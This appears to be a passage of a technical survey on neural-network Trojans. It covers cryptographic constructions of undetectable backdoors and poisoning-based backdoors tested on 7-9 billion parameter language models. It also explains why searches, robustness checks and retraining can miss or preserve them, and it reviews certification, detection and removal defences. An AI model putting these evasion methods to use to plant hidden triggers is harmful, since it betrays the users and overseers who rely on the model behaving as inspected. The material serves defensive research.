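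With the signature Trojan, even someone who reads the network's full description can't efficiently find a single input on which its output differs from the original network's. So a search that finds no trigger is no evidence that the network is clean. The signature also depends on the rest of the input, so a pattern that works on one application will generally fail on another. A network could therefore have no shared trigger even though its supplier can reverse every decision. However, an inspector might notice the part of the network that checks signatures, because the construction doesn't hide it.

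The Trojan in the random-weight networks has one fixed trigger, a pattern that the supplier can add to any input. Anyone who sees an application with and without the pattern can subtract one from the other to recover the trigger, then add it to any other application.

Goldwasser and colleagues call undetectable Trojans a roadblock to certifying robustness. Suppose that honest training always produced a perfectly robust network, and that a supplier could plant an undetectable Trojan in it. A sound verifier would never prove the Trojaned version robust, because every input has a small change that reverses its label. If the verifier ran efficiently and often proved honest networks robust, anyone could use its answers to detect the supposedly undetectable Trojan. An efficient sound verifier would therefore have to return "unknown" for nearly all honest networks too.

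This argument requires honest networks to be robust against changes as small as the trigger. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that in the lattice-based version, an attacker without the secret key can efficiently do better than the key holder. The key then gives its holder no special power, and those networks have no such robustness for a verifier to prove.

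The theorem for random weights also doesn't cover most networks in use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proof needs weights drawn from a known random distribution, and the weights of a fully trained network are not. Another approach uses obfuscation, which hides how a program works without changing what it does. This approach extends to deeper networks and language models but is far from practical, and Bogdanov and colleagues note that even the honest networks in that result must contain obfuscated circuits.

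Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, planted Trojans in ordinary ResNets and vision transformers. None of the defences they tried could neutralise the Trojans without making the network unusable. They conjecture, but do not prove, that detection is intractable in practice.

### A Trojan that unlimited computing time would hardly reveal

The 2022 theorems leave open whether a test with unlimited time could succeed. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that for some deep networks it would gain very little, even with every weight visible. The networks must meet three conditions:

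- The first layer multiplies the n input values by a table of random, normally distributed numbers and produces a shorter list of m values. Training never changes this table.
- The later layers neither greatly magnify small differences nor nearly erase large ones.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, like the brightness levels of a stored image.

The attacker changes only how the random table is drawn. If the first layer reduces n inputs to m values, the rate at which a test flags Trojaned networks can exceed its rate for honest ones by at most √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For a layer that reduces 10,000 pixels to 100 values, this limit is about 0.1, so a test that flags 5% of honest networks could flag at most about 15% of Trojaned ones. The limit shrinks as the first layer compresses the input more, and Bogdanov and colleagues describe an efficient test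 that nearly reaches it.

This part of the result doesn't depend on any cryptographic assumption. The hardness of lattice problems is needed only to show that nobody without the key can efficiently produce the same effect.

The effect is the opposite of an ordinary adversarial example. The key is a pattern that raises or lowers every input value by one, and adding it to any input barely changes the output. Because the first layer is linear, a pattern fifty times as strong also has little effect, provided the pixels stay within their range. An attacker could cover a photograph with visible noise and get nearly the same output as from the clean one. Bogdanov and colleagues warn that such pairs of images could cause false matches or missed detections in sensitive systems.

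A robustness check doesn't test whether a large change has almost no effect, so it would miss this Trojan. A proof that no trigger forces a particular label would miss it too.

Honestly trained networks of this type also have such patterns, but nobody can find them efficiently. The attacker's only advantage is knowing one. Inspecting the weights therefore reveals almost nothing, and even a defender who found a pattern couldn't conclude that someone had planted it.

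The second condition excludes most ReLU networks, because a ReLU turns negative values into zero, which erases the differences between them. Layers that preserve differences must also output at least as many numbers as they receive. A digit classifier that outputs ten scores would therefore qualify only if its first layer reduced the image to ten values or fewer. The theorem fits networks that turn an image into a long numerical description better than it fits classifiers.

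Wurm's proof that trigger detection is hard in the worst case neither implies these cryptographic results nor follows from them, as Wurm notes. Such a problem can still be easy for most networks, whereas the cryptographic results show that an attacker can deliberately produce networks on which every efficient test fails. These results apply only to particular constructions, and the 2022 theorems also depend on unproved assumptions.

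### What an attacker can hide with poisoned labels

In the constructions above, the attacker controls the random numbers or the network itself. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only add mislabelled examples to the training data has much less power. The paper considers Trojans that respond to any input that follows a rule, such as being written in a certain style, rather than to one fixed pattern. Blocking individual triggers does not stop such a Trojan because the attacker can always write new ones, so the defender needs to recover the rule.

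Suppose the attacker needs 2,000 labelled examples to teach the rule to a network. Once training succeeds, the Trojan's response to a new text shows whether the text fits the rule, so the training program has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with 2,000 examples of the same kind can run the same program and learn the rule about as accurately. If no efficient program could learn the rule, the attacker's training would have failed.

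Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules of the same form that each depended on a secret key. In the first rule, the key was a single position in the text, and the attacker's success rate and the defender's reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew. In the second, the key made the rule as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem, and both measures stayed no better than guessing.

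The defender no longer has to guess the form of the trigger, but needs labelled examples of inputs that do and don't set off the Trojan. Before an attack, the defender may have none. Kaneko suggests collecting them through red teaming (hiring people to attack the system) or from investigations after an incident. The defender can tolerate some wrong labels, but by a standard bound, may need about six times as many examples if 30% are wrong.

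The theorem doesn't show how to detect a Trojan. It also assumes that only the labels carry information about the rule, so it doesn't cover an attacker who designs special training inputs or edits the weights.

### Limiting what poisoned examples can do

A defender who trains the network but doesn't trust the data can limit the influence of any small group of examples. In partitioned training, the defender uses a fixed rule to divide the data into, say, 100 parts, trains a separate network on each part, and lets the networks vote. Each added example goes into one part, so it can change at most one vote. If 80 networks vote for 3 and 20 vote for 7, the attacker must change 30 votes to force a tie, so 29 added examples can't change the label, whatever trigger they carry.

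These numbers are small compared with real attacks. Even a unanimous vote of 100 networks is safe from only 49 added examples. An attacker who supplies 1% of a training set of 60,000 images controls 600. To withstand 600, the defender would need at least 1,201 networks, all in agreement and each trained on about 50 images.

A vote certificate computed for a stamped image guarantees only that the networks would have given that same stamped image the same label if the attacker had not poisoned the data. This means the poisoning did not change the label, but it does not rule out an accidental trigger, because the patch might also fool networks trained on clean data.

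To cover the whole attack, a certificate must allow for changes to both the training data and the test image. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) first did this by treating training and prediction as a single function. The method repeatedly adds random noise to the training data and the test image, then returns the most common label. If the noise is much larger than the attacker's changes, those changes can shift the vote only slightly. Tests on a subset of MNIST showed that certification was possible in principle, but the paper reports "limited" effectiveness. According to the survey *Backdoor Learning* (2020), *RAB* (2020) then compared different kinds of noise to get better bounds, and later work added voting among networks trained on random samples of the data.

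By October 2026, Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, had brought these approaches together. Their certificate sets four limits on the attacker:

- the number of training examples that the attacker changes
- the size of the change to each training image
- the change to each label
- the size of the change to the test image

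If the certificate holds, no attack within all four limits can change the label of that test image. The attacker may replace training examples but not add or delete any. RAB is the special case that adds noise but uses all the training data, and one earlier voting method is the special case that samples the data without adding noise.

The defender doesn't need to know the trigger's pattern or position, but has to choose the four limits. If the attack exceeds any of them, the certificate doesn't apply. For example, a certificate that limits changes to the test image to 0.1 per pixel doesn't cover a trigger that puts a white square in a black corner, however few training images the attacker poisoned.

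*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses another method, differential privacy, to obtain a joint certificate. Differential privacy limits how much a change in the data can affect the result of a random procedure. In its simplest form, no permitted change can alter the probability of any outcome by more than a fixed factor.

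Suppose noisy training and prediction give an image the label 3 with a probability of 90% and the label 7 with a probability of 10%. If an attacker can multiply the probability of a 7 by a factor of at most 4, it can rise only to 40%, so 3 still wins. With a factor of 6, it could rise to 60%, and 7 could win. When the defender adds noise in both training and prediction, the factors for the two stages multiply. A factor of 2 for each stage gives a combined factor of 4, which is low enough to certify the label.

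A single factor usually gives a loose bound, so the 2026 method tracks a curve of guarantees for each stage and combines the curves numerically. Its experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 combine noise on the test image with either partitioned training or noise added during training.

All these methods change how the defender trains the network. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) claims the first general, sound and complete method for certifying standard training. An exact method avoids the slack in approximate bounds, but the computation it needs will probably restrict it to small problems. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) also certifies the training process and suggests combining its approach with voting. But someone who receives only a finished network can't use any of these certificates, because they all depend on the training data.

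### Limiting one change shared by many inputs

A defender with only the finished network can instead try to prove that no single small change, called a universal perturbation, alters the labels of many inputs. Zeng and colleagues provide certificates of this kind, as do Xu and Singh. Xu and Singh measure a network's weakness by the largest share of inputs that one change within the bound can relabel. This is close to an attack success rate, but it counts every change of label, not only changes to one target.

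Their training method penalises changes that work on more than one image. For each training image, it trains the network to resist the damaging changes computed for the other images in the same batch, and any others within a small region around each.

In one comparison, the verifier certified an accuracy of 35.62% under any shared change within the bound, but at most 1.51% for networks from earlier methods of training against universal perturbations. Those methods trained networks to resist changes that a search had found, which may work well in practice without making the networks easy to verify. The low figure therefore doesn't show that an attacker could fool them on 98% of images. Even the network certified at 35.62% could misclassify up to 64% of images under one shared change, counting its ordinary mistakes.

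The certificate covers every pattern, planted or accidental, anywhere in the image, but the defender must assume a maximum change per pixel. A full-contrast patch usually exceeds the bounds that verifiers can handle.

### Detectors with a guarantee

In 2023, Zhen Xiang and colleagues proposed a certified detector, which is guaranteed to flag a Trojaned network if the trigger meets stated conditions. Roughly, the trigger must change the image only slightly and must keep working when the defender adds random noise. The method also limits how often it flags clean networks.

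Such a guarantee is compatible with the 2022 theorems only if its conditions exclude undetectable Trojans. Otherwise, an efficient detector that rarely flagged clean networks could tell Trojaned networks from clean ones. The basic signature trigger, for example, stops working under noise because changing one bit makes a signature invalid.

The defender doesn't need to know the exact trigger, but can't check whether an unknown trigger meets the guarantee's conditions. If the detector doesn't flag a network, the defender can conclude only that the network has no Trojan whose trigger meets those conditions.

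### Removing a Trojan without detecting it

A defender may be able to remove a Trojan's effect even if nobody can detect the Trojan. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to handwashing, which removes germs without anyone having to find them. Their method builds on an idea from the 1980s for correcting a faulty program by running it on random inputs.

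Suppose a supplier's program should multiply a number by 37 and keep the last three digits. The program is wrong on 10% of the numbers from 0 to 999, and the supplier chose which ones. A user who doesn't know the multiplier wants the answer for 5, which may be one of the corrupted numbers. The user can proceed as follows:

1. Pick a random number, such as 412.
2. Run the program on 412 and on 417, which is 412 + 5. The correct answers are 244 and 429.
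3. Subtract the first answer from the second to get 185, which is 5 × 37.

Each of the two numbers is random on its own, so the program's answer for each has at most a 10% chance of being corrupted. The result is right at least 80% of the time. If the user repeats this eleven times and takes the most common result, it is right about 99% of the time. The supplier can't prevent this by corrupting the program's answer for 5, because the user almost never asks for it.

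Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for some prediction tasks. When the true labels are close to a linear or polynomial function of the input, the defender can clean one prediction at a time. For another class of tasks, including those a shallow decision tree can solve, the defender can produce an entire clean model. In both cases the defender only runs the supplied network and assumes nothing about it beyond its accuracy, which can be measured. The cleaned predictions are guaranteed to be essentially the same whether or not the network had a Trojan, and to be accurate on average, though individual predictions can still be wrong.

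The defender no longer needs to know the trigger, but has to know that the true labels have the required structure. No such structure is known for photographs, and adding a random photograph to another doesn't produce an image whose label reveals the original photograph's label. The method must also take fewer resources than training a new network from trusted data, or the defender could do that instead.

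The defender needs to query the network on random inputs from the whole distribution. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proposed averaging the network's outputs on noisy copies of the input instead. With enough noise, this guarantees that a trigger below a chosen size can't change the output much, however the supplier built the network. But the supplier may know how much noise the defender adds and design a larger trigger that works despite it. The supplier can also make the network mislabel a particular input and everything near it. According to the 2024 paper, the noisy copies then agree on the wrong label, and the network's measured accuracy hardly changes.

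Further training isn't guaranteed to remove a Trojan either. The 2022 paper shows how to rewrite any network so that it computes exactly the same outputs but gradient descent doesn't change it. A defender could train the rewritten network on clean data indefinitely and the Trojan would remain. The rewrite adds one layer and increases the network's size proportionally.

### Checking the training instead of the network

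In the random-weight networks of 2022 and the deep networks of 2026, the attacker tampers only with the random numbers. A client can prevent this by supplying those numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client also demand a cryptographic proof that the supplier used those numbers when running the agreed training program on the agreed data. Checking the proof takes much less work than training the network, and the client doesn't have to look for a trigger.

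Producing the proof, however, takes the supplier considerably more work than the training. The client must also specify the whole training procedure, so the approach works when the supplier provides only computing power but not when the client depends on the supplier's expertise. And if the agreed data already contains stamped images with the wrong labels, a valid proof will show only that the supplier trained the network on them.
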